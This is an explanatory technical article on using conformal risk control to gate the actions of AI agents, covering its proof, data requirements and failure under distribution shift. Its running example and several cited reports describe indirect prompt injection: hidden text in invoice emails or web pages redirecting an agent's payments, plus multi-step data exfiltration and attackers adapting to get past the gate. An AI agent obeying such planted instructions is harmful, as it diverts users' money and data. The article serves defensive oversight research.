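# Distribution-free risk control for the actions of AI agents

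## How a calibrated gate decides whether an agent may act

Distribution-free risk control is a family of statistical methods that keep the average harm of automated decisions below a limit chosen by the user. The best known is conformal risk control. For AI agents, which are language models that act through software by sending emails, making payments or tapping buttons on a phone, these methods provide a gate, a rule outside the agent that executes or withholds each proposed action. Each proposal gets a risk score, which is higher when the action looks more dangerous, and the gate lets the action through only if the score is no higher than a threshold. Many safeguards work roughly like this, but these methods use labelled past cases to set the threshold, and a proof then bounds the average rate of harm. The proof assumes that the next case resembles the past ones. Since an agent's own actions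 can change what it meets next, the main question about these methods is whether the guarantee still holds when that happens.

### An invoice with hidden text

In an example from *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an office worker asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, and hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account. In this kind of attack, known as indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Criminals already try this attack. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, the firm Sublime Security saw fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, with an instruction for email agents in white one-pixel type. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports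 that Barracuda, another security firm, found phishing emails that target human readers and AI assistants at once. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes web pages whose hidden text pushes agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

The gate is one step in a loop. The agent first observes its situation, such as an email, the screen of the accounting program and the record of its own earlier steps. Its policy, the rule (usually a model) by which it chooses actions, then proposes one, say a transfer of $88,000 to an unfamiliar account. A scorer rates that specific proposal before the action happens, so it cannot see the result, and the gate then executes the action or abstains. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds this loop for phone agents without changing the policy. Its scorer is a separately trained model that sees the user's original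 goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed tap or keystroke.

If the transfer scores 0.85 and the threshold is 0.60, the gate abstains. What happens next depends on the system. In *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), the run stops and control passes to a human or a sandbox. CORA can also ask the user to confirm or send the agent back to reconsider, and *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds a fresh search for information or a switch to a safer tool. Rahman and colleagues work field by field, restoring the trusted account number if there is one and leaving the rest of the call unchanged. The choice matters because the agent does nothing further after a plain stop, whereas a retry sends it down a path that the past data may not contain.

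An episode is one complete run, from the user's request to the end. Paying the invoice might take six steps, and a combination of steps can cause harm even if no single step is harmful. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. If a gate checks only the last step, its input looks like an ordinary email with an attachment.

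### From past cases to a threshold

Setting the threshold requires a calibration set of labelled past cases used only for this purpose. Each case has a risk score and a yes-or-no harm label that records whether executing the action does harm. For the invoice, the label is "yes" if the money would reach an account the user did not intend. Somebody has to write down the definition of harm, and the guarantee covers only harm that fits it. Yu and colleagues, for instance, use a program that records an attack when a tool's output contains an attacker's objective and a matching action later succeeds. They acknowledge that their record of harms has not been independently audited for errors.

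The loss depends on the label and the gate's decision. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the action is harmful and the gate executes it, and 0 otherwise. A withheld payment therefore has a loss of 0, even if it would have been harmless. Losses can also be graded by severity. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which overlooking a stroke on a scan has a loss of 100 and the mildest mistake has a loss of 0.1. The harm budget, α, is the largest average loss the user accepts.

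Suppose a firm has 999 labelled payment proposals and a budget of 0.01. As the threshold rises from a level at which nothing passes, more proposals get through, so the number of harmful ones among them can never fall. Conformal risk control picks the highest threshold at which no more than nine harmful past cases would have passed. Adding one imaginary harmful case to stand in for the payment still to come gives ten in a thousand, which is the budget.

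The gate controls the executed-harm rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. This differs from the harm rate among executed actions, which statisticians call selective risk. If the gate receives 1,000 proposed payments and executes 200, eight of them harmful, the executed-harm rate is 0.8%, within a 1% budget, but 4% of the executed payments are harmful. Feng and colleagues confuse the two rates when they say that a budget of 0.01 means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their loss averages over all proposals, including those the gate withheld. *CASEL* (2026) does bound the harm rate among directly executed actions, but it requires the stronger assumption that the calibration cases are independent of one another.

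### The shuffled deck

Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines exchangeability as a joint distribution that stays the same under every reordering. For the 999 past cases and the next payment, this means that every order of the 1,000 was equally likely. Given the whole set but not its order, the next payment is therefore equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases. If ten of them are harmful and fall below a threshold that depends only on the whole set, the chance that the next payment is one of those ten is 1%.

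Exchangeable cases can depend on each other, but every order of them must be equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck meet this condition, even though dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. The steps of a single agent run do not, because some orders never occur. For example, the agent always opens the email before it drafts the payment. This is why *CASEL* takes only one record from each run for calibration, and why Yu and colleagues treat the whole episode as one case.

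Exchangeability can also fail between episodes, when new episodes come from a different distribution than the calibration episodes. This can happen when thieves learn which wording gets past the gate, when the firm replaces the model behind the agent, or when a supplier changes its invoice format because invoices in the old one kept getting held up.

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds whatever distribution the cases come from. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook, it doesn't require assuming a bell curve, smoothness or a well-fitted model, and it holds for any number of cases, not only in the limit of very many. It still requires exchangeability or something like it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a drastic example.

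The paper simulates a procedure for accepting updates that an agent proposes to itself, which relies on an overly optimistic automatic evaluator. In the calibration data, the evaluator's optimism was 0.05, but the true figure was 0.25. Even with 100,000 cases in each sample, the procedure accepted at least one harmful update in every one of the 3,000 simulated campaigns, because adding more unrepresentative data does not correct the error.

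*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that the guarantee is valid for any score, but its usefulness depends mainly on the score. For example, if one proposal in ten is harmful and the scores are random noise, the gate must withhold about nine proposals in ten, harmless or not, to keep executed harmful actions to 1% of all proposals. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets and future cases, so harm in a particular week of payments can exceed the limit even though the guarantee holds.

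### Other ways to stop a bad payment

If the firm picked a threshold by hand, such as blocking everything above 0.5, it couldn't tell how much harm to expect, because a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. *Look Before You Restore* (2026), on agents that repair damaged photographs, warns against reading a predicted harm of 0.2 as a 20% harm rate. A side analysis in the paper used five calibration sets of roughly 220 steps each to look for thresholds that would keep harm under 25%. Four sets gave thresholds between 0.46 and 0.66, and in the fifth no threshold qualified.

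A second model can act as judge. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains one to assess whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an outside attack, and whether the call is safe. Judges vary widely in how well they detect harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) measured how well small models rank harmful actions above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On AgentDojo, a test suite of office-type tasks with planted attacks, a Llama model scored between 0.50 and 0.65 depending on the prompt, while Qwen and Gemma models of similar size scored 0.79 to 0.82. A judge's verdict alone does not come with a stated rate of harm, but a calibrated gate can use the judge's score as its input.

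Fixed allow-or-deny rules are the more serious alternative. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks every tool call just before execution and compares its effects with the authority that the user's authenticated request grants. For the invoice, a rule might require that the account number come from the firm's supplier register. That would stop this attack every time the rule applied, which is better than stopping it on average, but it would also block payment to a supplier who had really changed banks. Rahman and colleagues grant that such systems can give strong guarantees about what untrusted text may influence, but point out that the systems offer no adjustable budget and no statistical bound on the violations that remain. Where someone can write a rule, it should probably come first. Calibration is for the remaining cases, where harm depends on context, and only calibration ties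 the threshold to a stated rate of harm.

### Where the methods come from

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to the history by Angelopoulos and Bates. The method turns a single prediction into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A 2002 version reserved part of the data for calibration alone, and Glenn Shafer coined the name in 2003. In 2021 Bates and colleagues extended the method from controlling missed answers to controlling any loss that shrinks as the set grows. Their risk-controlling prediction sets keep the average loss within a limit with, say, 90% probability over the draw of the calibration data. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, which also works when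 the loss rises and falls as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024), a 2022 preprint later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, bounds the expected loss directly. Its algorithm is simpler and needs less data than the two from 2021, but it lacks their separate assurance about the particular calibration set used.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 core papers and found almost no agent-focused work before 2024, then rapid growth into 2026. Gates on actions are part of that recent growth. In April 2026, CORA applied conformal risk control to single phone actions. In May, *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) proposed a rule that releases or withholds a model's output and re-tests its thresholds as verified results arrive. In June, *ToolChain-CRC* calibrated on completed runs,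 and in July, Rahman and colleagues gave each kind of field in a tool call, such as payee or message text, its own risk budget. By October, Yu and colleagues counted all harm up to the moment the gate stopped an episode. Over these months, the unit under control became both smaller, down to a single account number, and larger, up to a whole run.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can show what follows if the cases are exchangeable, and sometimes that every method needs such an assumption, but it can't show that a firm's invoices are exchangeable. Tests on recorded runs measure the tradeoff between harm and useful work. These tests favor the method because researchers usually split one log at random into calibration and test cases, which makes the cases exchangeable. Yu and colleagues also prove that a replay matches a live run only under certain conditions, including that the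 gate does nothing noticeable before its first refusal.

Harder tests let the distribution of cases change. An experiment can retrain the agent and check whether the old threshold still holds under the new policy, or put the gate among people and other agents who respond to what it lets through. In a live stream, the threshold is updated as outcomes arrive, and the relevant guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that with a stated probability it holds at every moment of the stream at once. Reports on deployed agents seldom allow a controlled comparison, but they can show whether the agent, its users and its attackers stay stable long enough for last month's cases to be evidence about tomorrow's payment.

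## The proof that harm stays within budget

The guarantee comes down to one inequality, and its proof takes about half a page. Let n be the number of calibration cases and τ a candidate threshold. H(τ) counts the harmful calibration cases whose risk score is τ or lower, which are the ones the gate would have let through. Conformal risk control picks the largest τ that satisfies

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

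With n = 999 and α = 0.01, this gives the limit of nine harmful cases from the earlier example. The added 1 is an imaginary harmful case that stands in for the next action. The claim is that the probability of the next action being both harmful and executed is then at most α.

### The imagined threshold

In their paper on conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by comparing the real threshold with one that nobody can compute. Someone who saw the next action's score and label in advance would have n + 1 labelled cases and need no stand-in for the next one. They would pick the largest τ at which the harmful cases let through make up at most a share α of all n + 1.

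The real threshold is never looser than this imagined one. The real test adds 1 to the count of harmful cases let through, whereas the imagined test adds the next action's actual contribution, which is at most 1. Every τ that passes the real test therefore passes the imagined test, so the largest τ that passes the imagined test is at least as high as the largest that passes the real one.

This step uses monotonicity. When τ rises, the gate still executes everything it executed before, and perhaps more, so the loss on the next action cannot fall. Since the real threshold is no higher than the imagined one, it gives a loss that is no larger.

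The last step is to bound the loss under the imagined threshold, and it is the only step that uses exchangeability. The imagined threshold depends on the n + 1 cases only as a set, so shuffling them does not change it. Given the set, exchangeability makes the next action equally likely to be any of its members. Its expected loss is therefore the average loss over the set, which the imagined threshold keeps at or below α. Because this is true for every possible set, the overall expected loss is also at most α.

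Suppose the firm uses thresholds in steps of 0.01, and the ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-lowest harmful scores among its 999 cases are 0.58, 0.62 and 0.65. The real threshold is 0.61, which lets nine harmful cases through. If the next payment is harmless, the imagined threshold is 0.64, which lets through the ten harmful cases allowed among the 1,000. If the next payment is harmful and scores 0.30, it counts as one of those ten, so the imagined threshold drops to 0.61. The two thresholds are equal whenever the real gate executes a harmful payment, because that payment always counts as one of the ten.

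In the example, thresholds just below 0.62 let nine harmful cases through, and 0.62 lets ten through. Without the steps of 0.01, there would be no largest valid threshold, because 0.619, 0.6199 and so on would all be valid. A program that returned 0.62 would violate the inequality, and with many tied scores it would violate it by a wide margin. Suppose a language model rates danger from 1 to 10, four harmful cases score 2 or lower, and thirty score exactly 3. A threshold of 3 lets all 34 through, so the firm has to use 2. The safe procedure is to fix a finite grid of thresholds in advance, including one at which nothing runs, and to take the largest grid value that satisfies the inequality. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle the same problem with a continuity condition on the loss, which for a gate amounts to executing only actions that score strictly below the threshold.

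### The smallest budget a firm can certify

Even if no harmful case passes, the left side of the inequality is 1/(n + 1). A budget below that leaves no valid threshold, so the gate must withhold everything. With 99 labelled cases, the smallest possible budget is 1%. A budget of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 cases, and none of the harmful ones may pass.

A different formula would not remove this floor. Suppose exactly one of n + 1 cases is harmful, and its position is random. With probability 1/(n + 1) it comes last, so the calibration set contains no harm, and a gate that executes everything after a harmless calibration set will execute it. Analysing the n calibration cases more carefully would not help, since they look the same whether the next one is harmful or not.

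When losses are graded by severity, the sum of the losses replaces H(τ), and the largest possible loss replaces the 1. If a diverted payment can cost up to $100,000 and the firm accepts an average loss of $50 per proposal, it needs at least 1,999 cases. Rare but very expensive mistakes, which a firm would most like to rule out, are therefore the hardest to certify. A firm that wants separate budgets for stolen money and leaked data can run the rule once for each and use the lower threshold, because lowering the threshold cannot raise either loss.

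Above the floor, the rule leaves little of the budget unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, the harmful scores have no ties, and harm is common enough for the budget to matter. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, no gate can use up a budget of 1%. Under these conditions, with 999 cases and a 1% budget, the expected loss is between 0.8% and 1%.

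The standard rule leaves more of the budget unused when the calibration set is small, and some of that waste is avoidable. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, compute the unused amount and use it to make a less cautious choice under the same guarantee. In an image classification test with 50 calibration cases and a budget of 15%, the standard rule had an average loss of 14.21% and theirs had 14.95%, which let them cut the average number of labels per answer from 10.77 to 8.92. A gate calibrated on 999 cases would gain much less from this method.

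### Harm per proposal and harm per executed action

The proof bounds the executed-harm rate, which is the share of all proposals that are both executed and harmful. The harm rate among executed actions equals that rate divided by the share of proposals the gate executes. A very cautious gate can therefore meet its budget even if many of the actions it executes are harmful. At an executed-harm rate of 1%, 5% of executed actions are harmful if the gate executes 20% of proposals, and 20% are harmful if it executes only 5%.

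The relevant rate depends on who is using it. A finance director who wants to estimate how many harmful payments will go through this month can multiply the executed-harm rate by the number of proposals. With 1,000 proposals and a 1% budget, the expected number is at most ten. An employee deciding whether to trust a payment that went through needs the harm rate among executed payments.

The proof does not carry over to that second rate, because tightening the gate can raise it. Suppose the earlier gate executes 200 payments, eight of them harmful, and a lower threshold would execute 100, six of them harmful. Total harm falls, but the harm rate among executed payments rises from 4% to 6%. This happens when the scorer gives some harmful payments very low scores, as it might if an attacker has learned to write invoices that look routine. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective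 Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that even some recent extensions of conformal risk control to adaptive thresholds or non-monotone losses target the average over all inputs rather than this ratio.

Bounding the error rate among the outputs a system releases requires a different method from bounding the average over all inputs, which counts every abstention as zero. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calls that average "effective risk" and targets the error rate among released outputs instead. Its method starts from the strictest threshold and computes an upper confidence limit for this error rate. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops at the first one whose limit exceeds the target. It excludes thresholds that release fewer than 20 calibration outputs. The result holds with a stated probability, such as 90%, if the calibration cases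 are independent and come from the same distribution.

Kotte tried this on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. At targets below 20%, the method certified only 51 to 80 combinations, depending on the confidence limit. This was mainly because the models were wrong far more often than the targets allowed. The tasks involved no agent actions, but an agent whose proposals are often harmful would present the same difficulty.

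### One firm has one calibration set

Conformal risk control guarantees that harm stays within budget on average over possible calibration sets, but a firm draws only one set and uses the threshold it produces. If that set contains unusually few harmful cases with low scores, the threshold will be too loose until the next calibration.

For independent cases without ties, we can calculate how often this happens. With 999 cases, a budget of 1% and nine harmful cases allowed through, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true executed-harm rate is above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%. The average over all calibration sets is still 1%, because sets with lower rates offset those with higher rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found a spread when they controlled the share of tumour tissue that a model misses in medical images, with a budget of 10% and 1,000 calibration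 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, part of which comes from the limited number of test images.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, a 2021 method by Bates and colleagues, guarantee with high probability that the true average loss stays within the budget, α. The user chooses a value δ, such as 10%, as the accepted probability of exceeding that budget. The user then computes an upper confidence limit for the loss at each threshold and picks the loosest threshold for which that limit, and the limit at every stricter threshold, is below α.

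The choice of confidence limit makes a great difference. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average. With 999 cases, no observed harm and 90% confidence, the limit is about 3.4%, so a firm could not certify a 1% budget even with a perfect record. It would need roughly 11,500 cases without harm. For losses that are either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial limit, which is the highest true rate at which seeing so few harms would still have a probability of at least δ. With no harm in 999 cases, this limit is 1 − 0.1^(1/999), or about 0.23%, roughly a fifteenth of Hoeffding's figure.

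With the exact limit, a firm that wants 90% confidence in a 1% budget may let five harmful cases through in calibration instead of nine. That is a small sacrifice for a gate that handles large payments, since an unlucky calibration sample is a poor excuse for a theft. The bound in expectation makes more sense for a firm that recalibrates often or runs many gates, because good and bad samples then average out. *Learn then Test*, which also covers losses that are not monotone, accepts a threshold only when a test rejects the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the budget, with a correction for testing many thresholds.

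### When a stricter gate can do more harm

So far, withholding an action has counted as harmless. In practice, holding a payment past its due date can get the electricity cut off. A gate that sends the agent back to try again may also lead it to a worse course of action than the one it blocked. Once such harms count in the loss, a lower threshold no longer guarantees a lower loss, so the monotonicity step of the proof fails.

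The failure can be as bad as the loss function allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues built a counterexample, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analysed further. Suppose that the strictest threshold never leads to harm, while at every other threshold each case does harm with probability 20%, independently of whether it does harm at the others. The budget is 10% and there are 50 calibration cases. The standard rule accepts a threshold if at most four of the 50 cases did harm there, so each unsafe threshold has a 1.85% chance of passing. With ten unsafe thresholds on the grid, the rule usually falls back on the safe one, and the expected harm rate is 3.4%. With a hundred, at least one unsafe threshold passes 85% of the time, and the expected harm rate is 17%.

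Increasing the data to 200 cases, with the same hundred thresholds, brings the expected rate in this example below 0.1%. In general, Aldirawi and colleagues prove that for n independent cases and a grid of m thresholds, the standard rule exceeds its budget by at most order √(log m / n), provided the strictest threshold is safe on average. They also prove that no bound of a smaller order holds for this rule. The possible excess is large compared with the small budgets that people want for agents. With 100 thresholds, it is 1.8 percentage points at 10,000 cases and 0.56 points at 100,000, which is more than half of a 1% budget.

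One repair is to replace each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone, so the original proof applies, but it can make the gate far too cautious. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, propose something less drastic on the way to their main subject, a method for regulating an agent's policy. Their generalised conformal risk control starts at the safe end and loosens the threshold as long as the inequality holds. It stops at the first failure, even if the inequality would hold again further on. For monotone losses this gives the same threshold as the standard rule. For others they prove that the expected loss is at most

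α + Kε.

K limits how fast the loss of a single case can change as the threshold moves, and ε is the average distance the chosen threshold moves when someone swaps one calibration case for another. The proof begins as before, with an imagined threshold that the real one never exceeds. The average loss over all n + 1 cases is within budget at the imagined threshold and at every stricter one. But the real threshold depends on which case was left out for testing, so in principle it could land each time on the value that is worst for that case. Prinster and colleagues give an example with three cases in which this happens and the expected loss is 1.5 times the budget. When the loss is smooth and the threshold is stable, the term Kε limits how far the expected loss can exceed the budget. If a firm knows K, it can run the procedure with a smaller budget so that the total stays within α.

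A yes-or-no loss is not smooth, though, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the gate lets a harmful action through. Some K always exists on a finite grid, but a jump of 1 between thresholds 0.005 apart makes K 200. Keeping the excess under one percentage point would then require ε below 0.00005. This does not matter for an ordinary executed-harm rate, because the loss is monotone and the original proof applies.

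Prinster and colleagues tested the procedure on answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into single claims, and a filter used a confidence score to choose which claims to keep. The loss was the share of kept claims that were false, which can go up when a stricter filter removes true claims. The researchers tried twenty budgets from 0.5% to 10%, with 200 thresholds and 25 random splits into calibration and test data, and added tiny random numbers to the scores to break ties. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the budget throughout. The procedure also kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* or the worst-loss repair, and often many more. This is good evidence that the procedure works when the calibration and test questions come from one shuffled pool. It supports the theorem less strongly, because this loss also moves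 in jumps and the bound guarantees little for it.

A second approach drops the smoothness assumption and relies only on stability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compares a rule calibrated on n cases with a reference rule calibrated on all n + 1. If leaving out one case raises the average loss by at most β, the expected loss exceeds that of the reference rule by at most β. The classical proof can then be split into two steps. The first shows that β is zero when the loss is monotone. The second, which works for any loss, uses β to limit how far the expected loss can exceed the reference rule's.

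This matters for the harm rate among executed actions, which Angelopoulos rewrites as an average loss over all proposals. The loss is α for a withheld action, 0 for a harmless executed action, and 1 for a harmful executed action. The average is at most α exactly when the harm rate among executed actions is at most α. For this loss, β is at most 2(1 − α)M/(n + 1) when α is below one half. Here M is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the ranking of scores when one case is removed, averaged over calibration sets. M stays small when the scorer ranks actions well, but it can be large if the running error rate stays near α over a long stretch of the ranking.

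Suppose M is 5, with 999 cases and a 1% budget. Then β is about one percentage point. Angelopoulos's corollary adds β directly to the permitted error rate, but the algebra seems to require first dividing β by the share of proposals executed, because β is an average over all proposals. If 20% are executed, the bound on the harm rate among executed actions is about 6% rather than 2%. The firm would also have to estimate M by resampling its own data, so the bound would not be proven. For small budgets and a few hundred cases, a high-probability method such as Kotte's is probably the safer way to control this rate.

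### Harm that the labels miss

Every result above concerns harm as recorded in the labels. In the medical test, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also labeled their claims true or false by comparing them with a reference answer. The experiment therefore shows only that the share of claims GPT-3.5-Turbo would label false stays within budget.

The gap between recorded and real harm is easy to state. A harmful action that the gate executes either carries the label "harmful" or carries the label "safe". The rule keeps the probability of the first kind at or below α, so

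true executed-harm rate ≤ α + P(harmful, executed, labelled safe).

For the next action, "labelled" means the label it would get from the process used for the calibration set. Suppose 5% of proposed payments are harmful and the labellers miss one in ten of those. If the gate executes all the missed ones, they add 0.5 percentage points, so with a 1% budget the bound on actual harm is 1.5%. If the gate blocks most of them, the addition is smaller. Labelling safe payments harmful does not weaken the bound, but it makes the gate stricter than necessary.

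More calibration data does not shrink the extra term. The term is likely to be largest when the same model, or a similar one, provides both the labels and the risk scores, because an invoice that the labeller wrongly marks as safe will then tend to get a low risk score and go through. Some harm cannot be seen at the time of labelling, such as the harm from a leaked password that a thief uses months later.

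A firm can estimate the extra term by thoroughly checking a random sample of past payments that were labelled "safe" and that the chosen threshold would execute, for instance by phoning the suppliers. If 300 such checks find no harm, the exact binomial limit gives 90% confidence that at most 0.77% of payments of this kind are harmful. If payments of this kind make up 20% of all proposals, the term is at most about 0.15 percentage points. The checks have to use evidence that the original labellers did not have, since people rereading the same email would probably repeat the same mistakes.

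## Where the proof stops: exchangeability and minimum abstention

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to treat the next case as equally likely to be any member of the full set. Whether the proof applies to an agent depends on what counts as a case, which could be a step, one argument of a tool call (such as the payee) or a whole episode.

### Steps, arguments or episodes

Calibrating on individual steps can exceed the risk budget, even though the gate decides once per step. Suppose the firm records 50 episodes of 20 steps each and pools them into 1,000 calibration cases. With a 1% budget, the standard rule allows up to nine harmful steps to be executed among those cases. Now suppose that exactly one of the 51 episodes, counting the next one, is an attack, and that its position is random. Every step in the attack is harmful and gets a low score. With probability 1/51, the attack is the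 next episode. The calibration set then contains no harm, and the gate executes all 20 harmful steps. The expected share of steps in the next episode that are both harmful and executed is therefore about 2%, twice the budget.

The error is that the imaginary harmful case added by the rule represents a single step, but the gate will next be applied to a whole episode. Averaging the loss within each episode and counting each episode as one case corrects this. A 1% budget then requires at least 99 episodes, however many steps each one has.

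Tool-call arguments have the same problem. Rahman and colleagues calibrate on every field with a given role, but they acknowledge that fields from one episode may be correlated, in which case the number of fields overstates the evidence. They describe a version with one field per episode but do not use it for their main results. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) makes no conformal claim for StepGate, its gate that decides at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one. The paper notes that such a guarantee would require exchangeability across steps, which it does not check.

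A budget per step also does not determine the risk of the whole run. If each of the six steps in paying an invoice has a 1% chance of executed harm, the chance of at least one harm in the run is between 1% and 6%, depending on how often harms occur in the same run. Lin and colleagues point out that errors within a run are correlated because each step builds on the agent's earlier output.

When each case is a whole run, the steps within it may depend on each other in any way. Opoku and Banahene prove this in *ToolChain-CRC*. The loss is computed from the complete run, so only the runs have to be exchangeable. Using whole runs leaves far fewer cases, and it doesn't address changes that make tomorrow's runs different from last month's.

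### How tomorrow's runs come to differ

Some changes come from outside the firm, such as a supplier's new invoice format, and the firm causes others by retraining the agent's policy or replacing the model behind it.

The gate can also change what the agent does next. If the gate only stops runs, the firm can usually work out how much harm each threshold would have allowed from a log recorded without a gate, because everything before the stop would have happened anyway. If the gate sends the agent back to try again, that log doesn't contain the second attempt. Second attempts at a threshold of 0.60 may also differ from those at 0.70, so each threshold can have its own distribution of episodes.

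Attackers who learn what gets past the gate are the worst threat, because they change the cases in the most damaging way.

For any of these changes, it matters whether the link between input and harm stays fixed. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of actions, distinguishes interventions that change only how often each input occurs from those that also change the outcome for a given input. Old data can be corrected for the first kind, called covariate shift.

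Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on what the firm records as the input. Suppose that, among payments with a risk score of 0.3, those to registered suppliers never do harm and 10% of those to unregistered suppliers do. Under the old policy, one in ten payments at this score goes to an unregistered supplier, so 1% are harmful. A new policy raises that share to half, so 5% are harmful. This is covariate shift if the firm records both the score and whether the supplier is registered, because only the mix of inputs has changed. It isn't if the firm records only the score, because payments with the same recorded input are now more likely to do harm. If an attacker gets a false account into the register, the link between input and harm changes in both cases, because some payments to registered suppliers now do harm.

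### How much harm a bounded shift can add

Let P be the distribution of calibration cases and Q the distribution of cases in deployment. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If the distance is 0.03, cases from P can be paired with cases from Q so that the two cases are identical in 97% of pairs.

Fix a threshold τ. "The next action is harmful and scores τ or lower" is an event, so its probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) higher than under P. This holds for every τ, and therefore for whichever threshold the calibration set produces, as long as the next case is independent of that set. Averaging over calibration sets gives

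expected executed harm under Q ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

The limit is the budget plus the distance, so a 1% budget and a distance of 0.03 give a limit of 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves this bound for a gate on a model's answers to mathematics problems. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

Executed harm reaches the bound if the three cases in a hundred that changed are all harmful, get low scores and replace cases that did no harm. An attacker would try to arrange this. If the three are harmless rent payments for a new office, executed harm does not rise. Chen and Li's sharper version therefore counts only the increase in low-scoring harmful cases.

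An earlier bound by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds the distance once for every calibration case. With 999 cases at a distance of 0.03, the extra term is about 30, which makes the bound useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Their proof replaces all the old cases with new ones, whereas Chen and Li change only the next case. The earlier bound is looser but applies more widely, because each calibration case may come from a different distribution.

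Chen and Li's experiments show that a rule calibrated on one set of problems can exceed its error budget on another, with no sign of this in the calibration data. They calibrated on a set of mathematics problems with a budget of 6.5% for wrong submissions. Their smaller model made so few errors there that the rule let every valid answer through. On a harder set, the same rule led to wrong submissions on 9.83% of problems with a short limit on output length and 12.83% with a longer one. Recalibrating on 300 of the harder problems reduced these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

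If the threshold affects what the agent encounters, each threshold τ has its own deployment distribution Q(τ). The argument still works at each τ, so the extra term becomes the average of TV(P, Q(τ)) over the thresholds that calibration may produce. Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.60 with probability 70% and 0.70 otherwise, and the distances are 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. The average distance is then 0.022, which raises the limit on expected harm to 3.2%.

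A firm usually cannot measure these distances. Emails and screens have too many features for it to compare their whole distributions, and a firm with enough labelled new cases to estimate the rise in low-scoring harm could recalibrate on them instead. The bound is more useful for planning. A firm that wants at most 1% harm in total and trusts that the distance stays below 0.005 can calibrate to a limit of 0.5%. If the distance could reach 0.01, that limit would have to be 0%.

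### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, a firm that knows how the mix of inputs has changed can do better than add a margin. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case a weight equal to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common its input is in deployment than in calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues carry this over to risk control. The gate uses the highest threshold at which

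(Σ wᵢLᵢ(τ) + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α.

Here wᵢ is the weight of past case i, Lᵢ(τ) is 1 if that case is harmful and would pass, and w is the weight of the new action. The only change to the proof is that, given the full set, the probability that the next case is a particular member is proportional to that member's weight, instead of being equal for all members.

Suppose payments to new suppliers made up 10% of the firm's 999 calibration cases and now make up 30% of current cases. Each new-supplier calibration case gets a weight of 3, and every other case gets 7/9, or about 0.78. One harmful payment to a new supplier then uses almost four times as much of the budget as one to an established supplier. The rule lets through at most two harmful new-supplier calibration cases when the next payment goes to a new supplier, and at most three when it goes to an established one. The threshold can therefore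 vary from payment to payment.

Unequal weights reduce the information in the data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which gives about 690 here instead of 999. Larger shifts lose more information. With 999 cases and a 1% budget, the gate must withhold every payment of a kind that has become more than about ten times as common, because the new payment's own share of the total weight exceeds the budget. If a kind of payment never occurred under the old distribution, its ratio is infinite and weighting cannot help.

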